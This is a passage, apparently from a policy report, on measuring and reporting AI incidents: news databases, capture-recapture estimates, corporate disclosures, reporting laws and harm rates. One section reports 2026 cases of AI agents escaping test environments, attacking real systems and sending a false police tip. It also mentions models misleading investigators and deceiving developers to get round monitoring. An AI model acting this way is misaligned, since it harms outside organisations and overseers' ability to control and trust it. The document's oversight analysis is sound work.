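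For the second comparison, the researchers sorted each month of both series into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", based on the number of events and the recent trend. The phases matched in 15.3 per cent of months, compared with 9.7 per cent expected by chance. That gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.062, or almost no agreement beyond chance.

The third used an algorithm that looks for lasting changes in the level of a series. It found five such changes in the collision reports, but only two of those also appeared in the database.

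| | AI Incident Database | California collision reports |
|---|---|---|
| Events per month | 0 to 4 | Up to 22 |
| Months in the phase "no evidenced occurrence" | 46 of 85 | None |
| Lasting changes found | February 2021, October 2022, November 2024 | April 2020, February 2021, December 2021, August 2023, November 2024 |

In October 2023 a car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, struck a pedestrian and dragged them 20 feet, and the company suspended operations. Its collision reports fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the AI Incident Database, however, self-driving incidents were more frequent in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. The difference could be chance, but Abraham and colleagues attribute it to the surge in press coverage. An official relying on the database would have seen no sign that the suspension reduced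 collisions.

The two series differ partly for reasons other than press bias. The database's series includes incidents outside California and crashes of Teslas under human supervision, which the state's testing reports do not cover. Its counts are also so small that the correlation would be weak even without bias. If collisions averaged nine a month with a standard deviation of five, and reporters covered 7 per cent of them at random, the correlation between covered collisions and all collisions would be only about 0.4. The kappa is low partly because the two series could not agree in the 46 months when the database had no incidents. In the other 39 months they agreed about 13 times, compared with about eight expected by chance. A fairer test would probably give the database a higher but still poor score.

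Abraham and colleagues then adjusted for miles driven. Mileage figures were available for only 48 months, from December 2020 to November 2024. In that time the cars drove 23.4 million miles in California and the database gained 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly number of incidents stayed roughly flat, while the rate fell by 0.023 per million miles each month. Over four years that would be a drop of about 1.1 incidents per million miles, a large improvement if it were real. But even if the rate had not changed, a trend at least this steep would appear by chance about 27 per cent of the time (*p* = 0.274).

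The researchers suggest that the number of incidents is explained by growth in driving rather than an increase in risk. Their data is consistent with this but cannot prove it, and dividing incidents from several places by miles driven in one state could bias the trend in either direction.

### Can experts do better?

Abraham and colleagues conclude that a panel of experts could judge the state of a risk from news-based data, but that statistics alone cannot. They note that during the COVID-19 pandemic governments had to act on incomplete case counts, so health agencies declared broad phases instead of waiting for precise estimates. Experts on self-driving cars would know which companies operate where, and could discard irrelevant incidents and recognise the important ones.

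The researchers did the exercise themselves instead of convening a panel, removing the Tesla incidents and concentrating on California. They assumed that companies do not make their cars more dangerous, so the number of incidents depends mainly on how much the cars drive. They then looked for incidents that marked a change in deployment, and chose Waymo's first incident in February 2016, a Cruise crash with several injuries in June 2022, and the Cruise accident of October 2023. Abraham and colleagues report in the abstract of their conference paper that expert reading "recovers regime boundaries the statistics miss".

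The evidence for this claim is weak. The experts' first date falls before the comparison period. The other two are six months and two months later than the nearest breaks in the collision reports, which are December 2021 and August 2023. With five breaks in the 74 months from January 2019 to February 2025, about three-quarters of the months are within six months of a break, and about a third are within two months. Somebody picking two months at random would do as well fairly often. The expert reading also missed the two breaks that the algorithm found in both series.

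The researchers knew the industry's history and had the collision data, so they were not making a prediction. One of them, McGregor, founded the database, which makes the unfavourable comparison with California's reports more credible but is a reason to want outside confirmation of the favourable claim about experts. A panel that assumes cars never become more dangerous also cannot detect an increase in danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that, with their reasoning, they identified changes in deployment rather than in underlying risk.

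To test the panels properly, researchers would choose several kinds of AI system with mandatory reports and give the database entries to experts who had not seen the official record. The experts would write down their dates and phases before someone else compared them with the record and with random guesses. Until somebody does this, nobody will know how accurate the panels' declarations are, though panels are a reasonable way to decide what to investigate next.

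### Estimating what every list has missed

When two lists cover the same harm, their overlap contains information about the cases that neither has. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then checking how many fish in a second catch have marks. Epidemiologists apply this method, called capture-recapture, to lists of patients or injuries. If the first list has *n*₁ cases, the second has *n*₂ and *m* cases are on both, the estimated total is

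*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

The numbers in the following examples are invented. List A has 200 incidents, list B has 150, and 50 are on both, so a third of the incidents on list B are also on list A. If list B is a fair sample of all incidents, list A must contain about a third of them, which makes the total about 600. The two lists contain 300 different incidents between them, so about 300 more are on neither list.

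Capture-recapture works only if both lists use the same case definition, cover the same place and period, and can be matched correctly. If 20 of the 50 shared incidents appear under different names and nobody matches them, the measured overlap falls to 30 and the estimate rises from 600 to 1,000. Keeping possible duplicates separate, as Allmendinger and colleagues did, is sensible when the aim is to avoid erasing incidents, but it would inflate a capture-recapture estimate.

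The lists must also be independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't change an incident's chance of being on the other. Two lists compiled from news reports are far from independent, because incidents the press didn't cover have no chance of getting onto either. Suppose there are 1,000 incidents and the press covers 300. List A includes 60 per cent of those, or 180, and list B includes half, or 150. If the compilers search the news independently, 90 incidents will be on both lists. The estimate is then 180 × 150 / 90 = 300, which is the number of incidents the press covered and leaves out the other 700.

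The estimate would probably fall short even of 300, because both lists are more likely to include famous cases. Suppose 100 of the covered incidents are famous and each list includes 90 per cent of them, while list A includes 30 per cent of the other 200 and list B includes 20 per cent. List A then has 150 incidents, list B has 130 and about 93 are on both, which gives an estimate of only 210. The large overlap would misleadingly suggest that the lists were nearly complete.

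A second list that does not depend on the press would solve much of this problem. If hospitals recorded 200 of the 1,000 incidents regardless of press coverage, about 36 would also be among the 180 on list A, and the estimate would be 180 × 200 / 36 = 1,000. But this works only for harms that can put someone in hospital, and only if reporters do not get their stories from the hospitals. With three or more lists, statisticians can allow for some dependence between them, but they still cannot estimate the number of harms that could never appear on any list.

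### Sources that do not depend on the press

Several existing systems collect reports of harm without relying on news coverage, and most could be adapted to AI. They differ in why people report and in whether anyone can calculate a rate of harm from the reports.

| Source | Why the information arrives | Can it give a rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential reports from professionals | They want to prevent a repeat and have some protection from punishment | No, because nobody knows what share of events people report |
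| Sentinel hospitals | Staff ask every patient the same questions | Yes, for injuries that need treatment |
| Poison centres and helplines | Callers need urgent advice | Only a rate of calls |
| Complaints to companies | Users want a refund, a repair or an apology | Only a rate of complaints, if the company discloses usage |
| Lawsuits | Injured people want compensation | No |
| Company filings | Securities law protects investors | No |

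The best-known confidential system is in American aviation. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report their own mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes identifying details before releasing the reports. NASA does not enforce aviation rules. The Federal Aviation Administration does, and it generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days. McGregor attributes the success of such systems to a culture that treats a first failure as a chance to learn instead of a reason to punish.

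In April 2025 MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, opened a similar scheme for attacks on AI systems, where companies can confidentially share incidents such as tampering with a model. Extending this to harm that AI systems cause would be more difficult. McGregor argues that companies avoid writing down such cases mainly because people who sue them could obtain the records. Aviation's waiver covers penalties from the regulator, not private lawsuits, so copying it would not remove this fear. Abraham and colleagues suggest protecting companies from liability when they disclose near misses. Near misses are a good place to start, since no injured person would lose the right to use the evidence.

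McGregor advises governments to collect security incidents first, because they already have procedures for sharing data on software vulnerabilities and would face less political resistance. This is practical, but starting with security incidents would leave out most of the harms discussed so far, including the Santa Monica crash, where a car hit a child although nobody had attacked the car.

In sentinel surveillance, an agency chooses a limited number of sites and has them look for every case of a certain kind, instead of inviting reports from everyone. Some American emergency rooms record product injuries this way. Suppose an agency picked 100 of a country's 5,000 hospitals at random and had staff ask every injured patient whether an automated vehicle, a robot or a chatbot's advice was involved. If they found 12 cases in a year, the national estimate would be 12 × 50 = 600. Because the count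 is so small, chance variation means the true figure could be anywhere from about 300 to 1,050. The estimate is imprecise, but unlike a count based on news reports, it would not rise just because the press became interested.

Poison centres receive information because they offer help. A parent whose child has swallowed detergent calls for advice, and the centre records the substance, the dose and the outcome. Crisis lines and fraud helplines could do the same for AI by asking whether a chatbot or a cloned voice was involved. Banks are also well placed to notice some harms. In a December 2026 entry in the OECD's monitor, staff at a bank in Taiwan and the police recognised AI-generated images in a romance scam against an 81-year-old man and intervened. But none of these organisations would learn about a harm that the victim does not notice or does not connect with AI.

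Companies already hold many user complaints and bug reports, which McGregor calls "incident analogues". These include many problems too minor for newspapers to report, and companies can compare them with product usage. But companies seldom publish them, and moving a complaint button to a more visible place could suddenly double the count.

Court filings are public and more detailed. They name the product, describe the sequence of events and may lead to the release of internal documents. But they give one side's account, they often come years after the harm, and lawyers prefer cases with large damages and a defendant who can pay. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. Each of those complaints could become a case record, but the number of lawsuits is a better indicator of the chances of winning than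 of how often harm occurs.

### What companies tell investors

Companies listed on American stock exchanges must disclose material risks in their filings, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. In the peer-reviewed study *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) checked whether known AI incidents appear in these filings. They fixed their method in advance and started with 1,389 incidents from the AI Incident Database dated 2019 to 2026. They could match 307 of these to 21 listed American companies. Most of the rest involved private companies, organisations they could not identify with confidence, or people and groups the database did not name.

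For each of the 307 incidents, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports for the following 12 months.

| Strongest disclosure found | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only a general warning about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

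Only 84 of the 278 general warnings matched both the technology and the harm, and the rest were only loosely relevant. An investor could not learn from a warning that AI "may be inaccurate", for instance, whether the company's chatbot had already hurt someone.

The main result is fairly robust. On a second reading, the researchers moved one case from the legal category to the first category, which would raise the first category's count from four incidents to five. Between five and seven incidents received any substantive disclosure, depending on how one classifies the doubtful legal cases. The researchers also read all the relevant filings for 40 incidents in the bottom two categories and found nothing that their search had missed. With a check of that size, the miss rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent, which could add some 20 disclosures, but more than 90 per cent of the incidents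 would still be absent from the filings.

The few disclosures mostly concerned incidents that had cost the company money or led to formal legal proceedings. The property company Zillow reported a financial effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million related to Cruise. The severity of the harm made no detectable difference to whether companies disclosed an incident, although seven cases are too few to rule one out. Companies made substantive disclosures about two of the 42 severe incidents and four of the 215 least serious ones.

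The companies did not necessarily break the law. An injury can be devastating for the victim and still too small to matter to an investor in a company as large as Alphabet, which accounted for 86 of the incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues found a similar pattern in 1,901 incidents from all three databases. Companies had reported 33 of them, or 1.7 per cent. About half of the incidents involved a kind of risk that the company disclosed in general terms before or after the event. That share was 67 per cent for failures of AI systems, which can lead to recalls and lawsuits, but 2 per cent for harms to society such as disinformation.

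Both studies drew on the AI Incident Database, so they are not fully independent. They also started with incidents the press had already found and looked for them in the filings. For surveillance, it would be more useful to start with company filings and check them against the databases, to see whether the filings contain any harm the press had missed.

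## Requiring developers to report and investigate incidents

Securities law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, which leaves out most harm to individuals. A few newer laws address harm directly by requiring frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to report serious incidents to a government agency. An early occasion to apply these laws came in 2026, when several companies' models reached real outside systems during testing, but none of those events clearly met the American states' threshold for a report.

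### What the laws required in December 2026

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and they must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The statute lists four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without permission, or alters or steals them, and a death or bodily injury results
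- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and a death or bodily injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The event must also arise in one of a few ways, such as when a model helps someone make a biological weapon or carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

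New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027. They use essentially the same definition but give developers only 72 hours to report an incident (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026). New York's requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois will also require yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

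The European Union's AI Act has two separate reporting duties. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Both use the term "serious incident", which means that an AI system directly or indirectly led to one of these:

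- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Article 55 | EU Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
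| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for disrupted infrastructure |
| Who sees the report | Office of Emergency Services, or public safety authorities in the 24-hour cases | DIGIT, a new state office | The EU's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | The national market surveillance authority |
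| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers | $1 million for a first violation | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Set by each member state |

Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to impose fines under it since August 2026. The rules for high-risk systems were also due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them. In May 2026 the EU's legislators provisionally agreed on December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for those built into products. Article 73 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but it depends on them to determine which systems are high-risk, so it is unlikely to produce many reports until they apply.

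California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymous, aggregated information about the reports every year, starting in 2027. In principle, this is the beginning of official surveillance, but each summary can only include incidents that meet the case definition, and the first may include very few.

### Federal demands without a federal law

No US federal law clearly requires a developer to report that a model has broken out of a test, as Fischer and Presta note. The White House has tried to get reports by other means. In September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord with President Donald Trump, who has called it "morally binding". In October Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which told companies to report rogue behaviour by their products and remedy it immediately, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). Its leaders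 warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

The task force did not say what would happen to a company that ignored this. It discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, on 15 October, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, took on building a system for AI companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards). A month later, Michael described progress on national reporting standards, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026).

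On 16 October the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents, AI systems that take actions on their own. It defines a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set, whether or not the event affects anyone outside the company. An agent's obedience to instructions planted by an attacker does not count as the primary cause of a control incident. The document also defines a "control near miss" as an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident.

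These definitions are based on control rather than harm, so they differ from the public health terms. If an agent escapes from its test environment and hurts nobody, that is a control incident, but an epidemiologist would call it a hazard or a near miss. Conversely, an agent that gives a patient lethal advice while staying within its instructions has caused an incident only in the public health sense. A reporting form could avoid this confusion by including separate questions about whether control failed and who was harmed.

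In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) lists voluntary practices that go beyond notification. They include tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agent did, a root-cause analysis, and stronger controls before the system resumes work.

### When models reached real systems

In the best-known case of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment during a security test that summer and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI published a technical report and let an outside group investigate. According to Reuters, other companies then found or disclosed similar events, often weeks or months after they happened and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them.

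| Event | Timing | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer | OpenAI told the government a month after discovering the breach | OpenAI emailed a general public inbox |
| Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems during an outside laboratory's test | Google waited nearly two months to tell the public | *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment |
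| An Anthropic model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website | The model filed them in May and August, and Anthropic disclosed them in October | Anthropic reported the episode itself |
| An Anthropic model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police | The model sent it in July, and Anthropic detected it in late September | Anthropic told the police in early October |

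California officials said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The attack did not clearly fit any of the four categories in SB 53. The two covering stolen weights and loss of control require a death or bodily injury, and none was reported. The category for harm from a catastrophic risk requires something on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Only the deception category comes close, since the agents did get round controls. But the state would have had to show three things, all of which OpenAI's lawyers could contest: that the agents deceived OpenAI, that this revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and that the test was not designed to provoke such behaviour.

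SB 53's threshold for reporting is much higher than the threshold for recalling defective cars, since NHTSA can order a recall without showing that anyone was hurt. Under a car law written like SB 53, a manufacturer whose brakes kept failing would usually not have to report the failures until they had injured someone.

The European definition fits the Hugging Face case only slightly better. OpenAI notified the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. But the attack caused no death or injury, and arguably no serious harm to property or breach of fundamental rights. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, though Fischer and Presta point out that this guidance is not binding. The AI Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place "in real world conditions".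 Lawyers could dispute whether that exception covers a test that was meant to be a simulation but reached the real world by mistake.

All of these events look like control incidents under the federal practices, though the word "uninstructed" could make some of them harder to classify. In four cases described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. The testers wanted the models to attack something, but not a real organisation. The federal definition covers implicit limits on a task as well as explicit ones, so it probably covers these cases.

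A lower threshold would have helped in some cases but not in others. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government, which would have broken both California's 15-day deadline and New York's 72-hour one if either had applied. Anthropic told the police about the false tip within a week or two of finding it, which might have satisfied California's deadline, but the company had taken about two months to notice that its model had contacted the police. A deadline that starts at discovery does not make companies find incidents sooner, and it gives them a slight incentive not to look. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring companies to monitor their agents' outside connections and to record the dates of the event, its detection and the report. An agency could then publish how long each company took to detect incidents and how long it then took to report them.

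### Seven choices in designing a reporting system

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines reporting in nine American industries where failures are dangerous, including nuclear power, aviation, dams and pesticides. It describes reporting systems in terms of seven design choices. The right-hand column below applies this scheme to SB 53.

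| Dimension | Options | California's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from failures, or holding companies accountable | Some of both |
| Who submits and receives reports | Companies, employees, users, victims, governments and others | Developers must report to a state agency, and the public may |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety, and security if someone is hurt |
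| How far the risk has materialised | Hazard, exposed hazard, near miss or harm | Harm, with one exception for deception |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for developers |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, since public records requests do not reach the reports |
| What happens next | Sharing, disclosure, audit or regulatory action | A yearly summary, and fines for failing to report |

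A reporting system's goal constrains most of its other design choices. Learning from mistakes requires people to report them, which they do more freely to someone who cannot punish them, but accountability depends on punishment. Wei and Heim found that systems with both goals are rare in practice, and suggest building separate ones, as aviation does with NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

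SB 53 partly avoids the conflict, because it fines companies for failing to report and not for the incident itself. But it also fines a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework, and an honest report may reveal such a violation.

Wei and Heim also argue for collecting reports from many kinds of people, since each group sees different events. In a study they cite, the FAA's systems captured an estimated 91 per cent of collisions between aircraft and wildlife. Most reports came through one channel, but air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent and added details to another 7 per cent that others had already reported. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers. The equivalent for AI would be separate channels for a developer's engineers, the businesses that use its models and the people affected. In the Gemini and Philadelphia cases, the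 outside laboratory and the police were well placed to know something the developer did not.

GovAI wants reporting laws to cover near misses, and to cover what models do during training, evaluation and internal use as well as after release. Both proposals follow directly from the 2026 cases. Near misses are more frequent than harms, so they can reveal a failing safeguard sooner. However, they are harder to define, and a company with good monitoring will report more of them than a careless one.

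### Open models and other companies' agents

All three state laws target developers of very large models. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that this leaves out a growing share of the risk. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated a worm (a program that spreads by itself between computers) that ran on freely available AI models. When people run such a model on their own machines, its developer cannot see what it does and has nothing to report. The amount of computing used in training is also a poor measure of an agent's opportunities for harm. A modest model with access to a company's bank account may be more dangerous than a far larger one that only answers questions.

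By early 2026 developers had released hundreds of thousands of agent tools. Half of the agents people downloaded were designed to work in unconstrained environments, and most of those could browse the web or control a computer. Matias and Zhang would therefore base the reporting duty on an agent's autonomy, tools and setting, and extend it along the supply chain to the businesses that build and run agents.

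They identify a real gap, but a duty on everyone who runs an open model would be impossible to enforce, because someone who uses one to commit fraud won't report it. A narrower rule could cover organisations that let agents act in hospitals, banks, power systems and public services, plus the companies that host agents for others. Regulators can find these organisations, and many already report other kinds of failure. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists how to divide responsibility between developers, deployers and users as one of the issues that still need work.

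### What carmakers had to report

The closest existing model is an order that NHTSA issued in June 2021, using powers it already had. It covers makers and operators of automated vehicles, and carmakers whose driver-assistance systems can steer and control speed at the same time. These companies must report certain crashes if the system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. The original version required a report within one day if a crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, hit a pedestrian or cyclist, set off an airbag or left a vehicle needing a tow. Companies reported minor crashes of automated vehicles monthly.

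NHTSA amended the order in 2021, 2023 and 2025. The 2025 version extended the one-day reporting deadline to five days and set a minimum of $1,000 in property damage for reporting minor crashes. It also stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes in which a towed vehicle was the only trigger. These changes reduced the companies' reporting work, but they lowered the number of reported crashes without making cars safer.

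The order also shows how a company's equipment can affect how many crashes it reports. In NHTSA's first summary, published in June 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of 392 reported crashes with driver assistance, or 70 per cent. Tesla had many such cars on the road, and those cars sent crash data to the company automatically. Other manufacturers often heard of a crash only if a customer complained. NHTSA warned readers not to compare companies using these figures.

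Companies can also leave the most important fact out of a mandatory report. After a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, the company's first reports to NHTSA did not mention the dragging. Cruise agreed in 2024 to pay a $1.5 million penalty. NHTSA could identify the omission because the crash was on video, which is a good reason to require AI developers to preserve their logs.

In two older cases, authorities received reports but did not act in time. In the 1990s the treads of some Firestone tyres peeled off at speed, mostly on Ford Explorers, and many of the vehicles rolled over. NHTSA eventually received complaints describing 271 deaths. In July 1998 an analyst at the insurer State Farm sent the agency 21 claims about the tyres. Sue Bailey, then head of NHTSA, told Congress in September 2000 that the agency had also received 46 reports over nine years. Officials had seen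 nothing unusual in these numbers because so many of the tyres were in use and tyres fail for many ordinary reasons. They opened an investigation only in May 2000, after a Houston television station's coverage had brought in more complaints.

Ford and some lawyers for injured drivers had better information than NHTSA. Ford had replaced tyres in Saudi Arabia and several other countries, and American law did not require the company to report the replacements. Bradsher reported in the *New York Times* in 2001 that the lawyers had noticed the pattern in 1996 but kept quiet because they feared that an inconclusive federal investigation would hurt their lawsuits. Congress responded in November 2000 with the TREAD Act, which required manufacturers to report foreign recalls and regularly submit data on injury claims, complaints and warranty repairs.

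The new data did not prevent the next failure. Some General Motors cars, including the Chevrolet Cobalt, had an ignition switch that could slip out of the "run" position if the driver's knee or a heavy key ring knocked the key. This shut off the engine and disabled the airbags. According to Anton Valukas's 2014 investigation for the company, General Motors engineers knew about the stalling by 2004 but classified it as a matter of customer convenience. They took years to connect the stalling to the airbag failures.

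NHTSA missed the connection too. In 2007 one of its officials proposed an investigation of airbags that had failed to inflate in these cars, citing 29 complaints, four fatal crashes and 14 reports from the company's field staff. A review panel saw no trend that set the cars apart and declined to open one, according to a 2014 account by the House Energy and Commerce Committee's staff. In a report the agency already had on one fatal crash, investigators had noted the position of the key and the company's bulletin about it. General Motors began recalling the cars only in February 2014, and its compensation fund later accepted 124 claims for deaths.

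The Firestone and General Motors cases are better evidence that an agency needs people who can follow up reports than that mandatory reporting doesn't work, as they are sometimes cited to show. In the General Motors case, stalling engines and airbags that failed to deploy were in different categories, so a count of either would have shown only part of the problem. Somebody had to read the crash investigation alongside the complaints. An AI agency could make the same mistake if it filed one escape under cybersecurity and another under human error when the same model behaviour contributed to both.

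### Independent investigation and shared lessons

Most of GovAI's remaining proposals deal with what happens after an event. It recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was voluntary and limited. It produced concrete lessons but left important questions open. EU rules do not require an outside investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

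GovAI would specify which data developers must preserve so that investigators have evidence. It also wants more reliable ways to identify whose agent did something, because a company under attack may see only unfamiliar traffic and not know that it comes from an AI system or whom to call. After the investigation, developers would have to plan how to fix the failure, and the regulator would check that they had done so and share what was learned.

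In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but cannot fine anyone or write rules, and lawyers cannot use its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. An AI equivalent would need access to models, logs and staff. It would also need its own technical experts, because Matias and Zhang warn that training can reward models for misleading investigators and that nobody has a reliable way to prevent this. An investigator who questions a model about its behaviour should check every answer against the logs.

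### Cost, secrecy, liability and over-reporting

The largest developers can easily afford to file a few reports. Monitoring agents, storing logs and investigating near misses cost more, but a company that gives its agents internet access has good reasons to do these things anyway. Cost is a stronger objection to the wider duties that Matias and Zhang favour, because a small business may have nobody who can analyse a failure. Matias and Zhang suggest infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper. A small deployer could send a short form and its logs and leave the analysis to someone else.

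Companies also worry that reports will reveal trade secrets or teach attackers how to repeat an attack. This is a good reason to keep technical details confidential, at least until the company has fixed the weakness, but a weak reason to withhold the date, the type of system, the kind of harm and the delay before detection. Under the automated-vehicle order, companies could mark their descriptions of crashes as confidential, and Tesla routinely did. Outside researchers then had the codes without the descriptions, which made it difficult to check whether the codes were right. California's plan to publish only aggregated information will create a similar problem.

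Liability is harder to deal with. Companies already fear that people who sue them will obtain their records, and Hoefer points out that regulators and prosecutors could also use a candid report. Companies currently face little risk of prosecution for a rogue agent's hacking, because the main federal computer crime law requires proof of intent. But senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. If Congress agreed, companies would have more reason to prevent such incidents, but also to keep quiet about them.

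GovAI proposes pilot schemes for safe harbours, which protect a company from some legal consequences if it reports early and honestly. The White House is taking a similar approach to cyber threats in general. In a memo of 7 December 2026, it told agencies to spend a year encouraging voluntary reports and to propose ways to reduce the liability that reporting creates (Stan, 2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat*). Companies would still have to fix the weaknesses they reported.

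If the protection covered the harm itself, victims would lose their claims and companies could escape liability by reporting first. A narrower version would reduce or waive the regulator's penalties and keep the report out of court, while leaving victims free to prove their case with other evidence. Excluding companies that report late or conceal something would also be sensible.

The last objection is that agencies will be overwhelmed by reports, and NHTSA nearly was. In a 2015 audit, the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that one person did the first reading of about 330 consumer complaints a day and set aside roughly nine in ten. AI reports could arrive even faster if they include near misses. If five developers each recorded 200 near misses a week, and an analyst could properly examine 50 reports in that time, the agency would need 20 analysts to keep up.

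Developers need to send only a few of those reports as separate documents. If they sent full reports on the most serious 2 per cent, the agency would receive 20 a week, well within one analyst's capacity. For the rest, they could send monthly counts by type and keep the logs. The agency could then see if a type of near miss doubled and ask for the relevant logs. It should also request a random sample of the near misses that developers rated as minor, because developers can misjudge severity, as General Motors did when it rated its stalling engines as minor.

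## Turning incident counts into rates

Even if developers reported every incident, the agency receiving the reports would only have a count, and a count can rise when nothing has become more dangerous. The number of incidents on record is a product of three things:

recorded incidents = harm per unit of exposure × amount of exposure × share of harms that someone records.

Suppose people have 10 million conversations a month with a medical chatbot, 20 in every million lead to harm, and one harm in ten is recorded in a database. Doubling the number of conversations, the rate of harm, or the share of harms recorded would double the database's count.

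| | Harms per million conversations | Conversations | Share recorded | Actual harms | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting month | 20 | 10 million | 10% | 200 | 20 |
| The chatbot gets worse | 40 | 10 million | 10% | 400 | 40 |
| More people use it | 20 | 20 million | 10% | 400 | 40 |
| Reporters take an interest | 20 | 10 million | 20% | 200 | 40 |

The last column alone doesn't show which of the three changes occurred, although they call for different responses. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls this the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field.

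Analysts can compare harm rates between two years without knowing what share of harms a database records, as long as that share stays the same. The share cancels out when they divide one year's count by the other's, so they need only the growth in exposure. If the count rises by half while use triples, harm per use has halved. But if growing interest among reporters raised the share recorded, the rate fell by more than half.

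### A monitoring question

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues built a method on such comparisons in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*. The analyst starts with a question that specifies the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count and the timeframe. In their main example, the subjects are conversations between American users and chatbots. The opportunity arises when a user seeks support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is a response that encourages or fails to discourage them, and the timeframe is a calendar year.

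Defining the opportunity for harm is often the hardest part. For AI in hospitals, Santoro suggests three possible denominators: every output the software produces, every decision in which a clinician responds to its recommendation, and every patient encounter in which it is active. The choice can change how hospitals compare. If two hospitals each treat 10,000 patients with AI tools and record 30 harms, both have 3 harms per 1,000 patients. But if one hospital's software produces 100 outputs per patient and the other's produces 20, the first has 30 harms per million outputs and the second has 150. A hospital could therefore lower its rate per output by installing software that produces more alerts.

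The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for two periods. Mengesha and colleagues sort the evidence for each estimate into four tiers.

| Tier | Where the estimate comes from |
|---|---|
| 1 | An authoritative source that measures it directly, such as mandatory crash reports |
| 2 | Several partial sources that the analyst combines |
| 3 | Experts who agree on a plausible range |
| 4 | No estimate, because the experts cannot agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100 |

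The weaker of the two estimates determines the confidence in the result. The direction of the two trends then gives one of four classes.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating: respond urgently | Concentrating: protect those still exposed |
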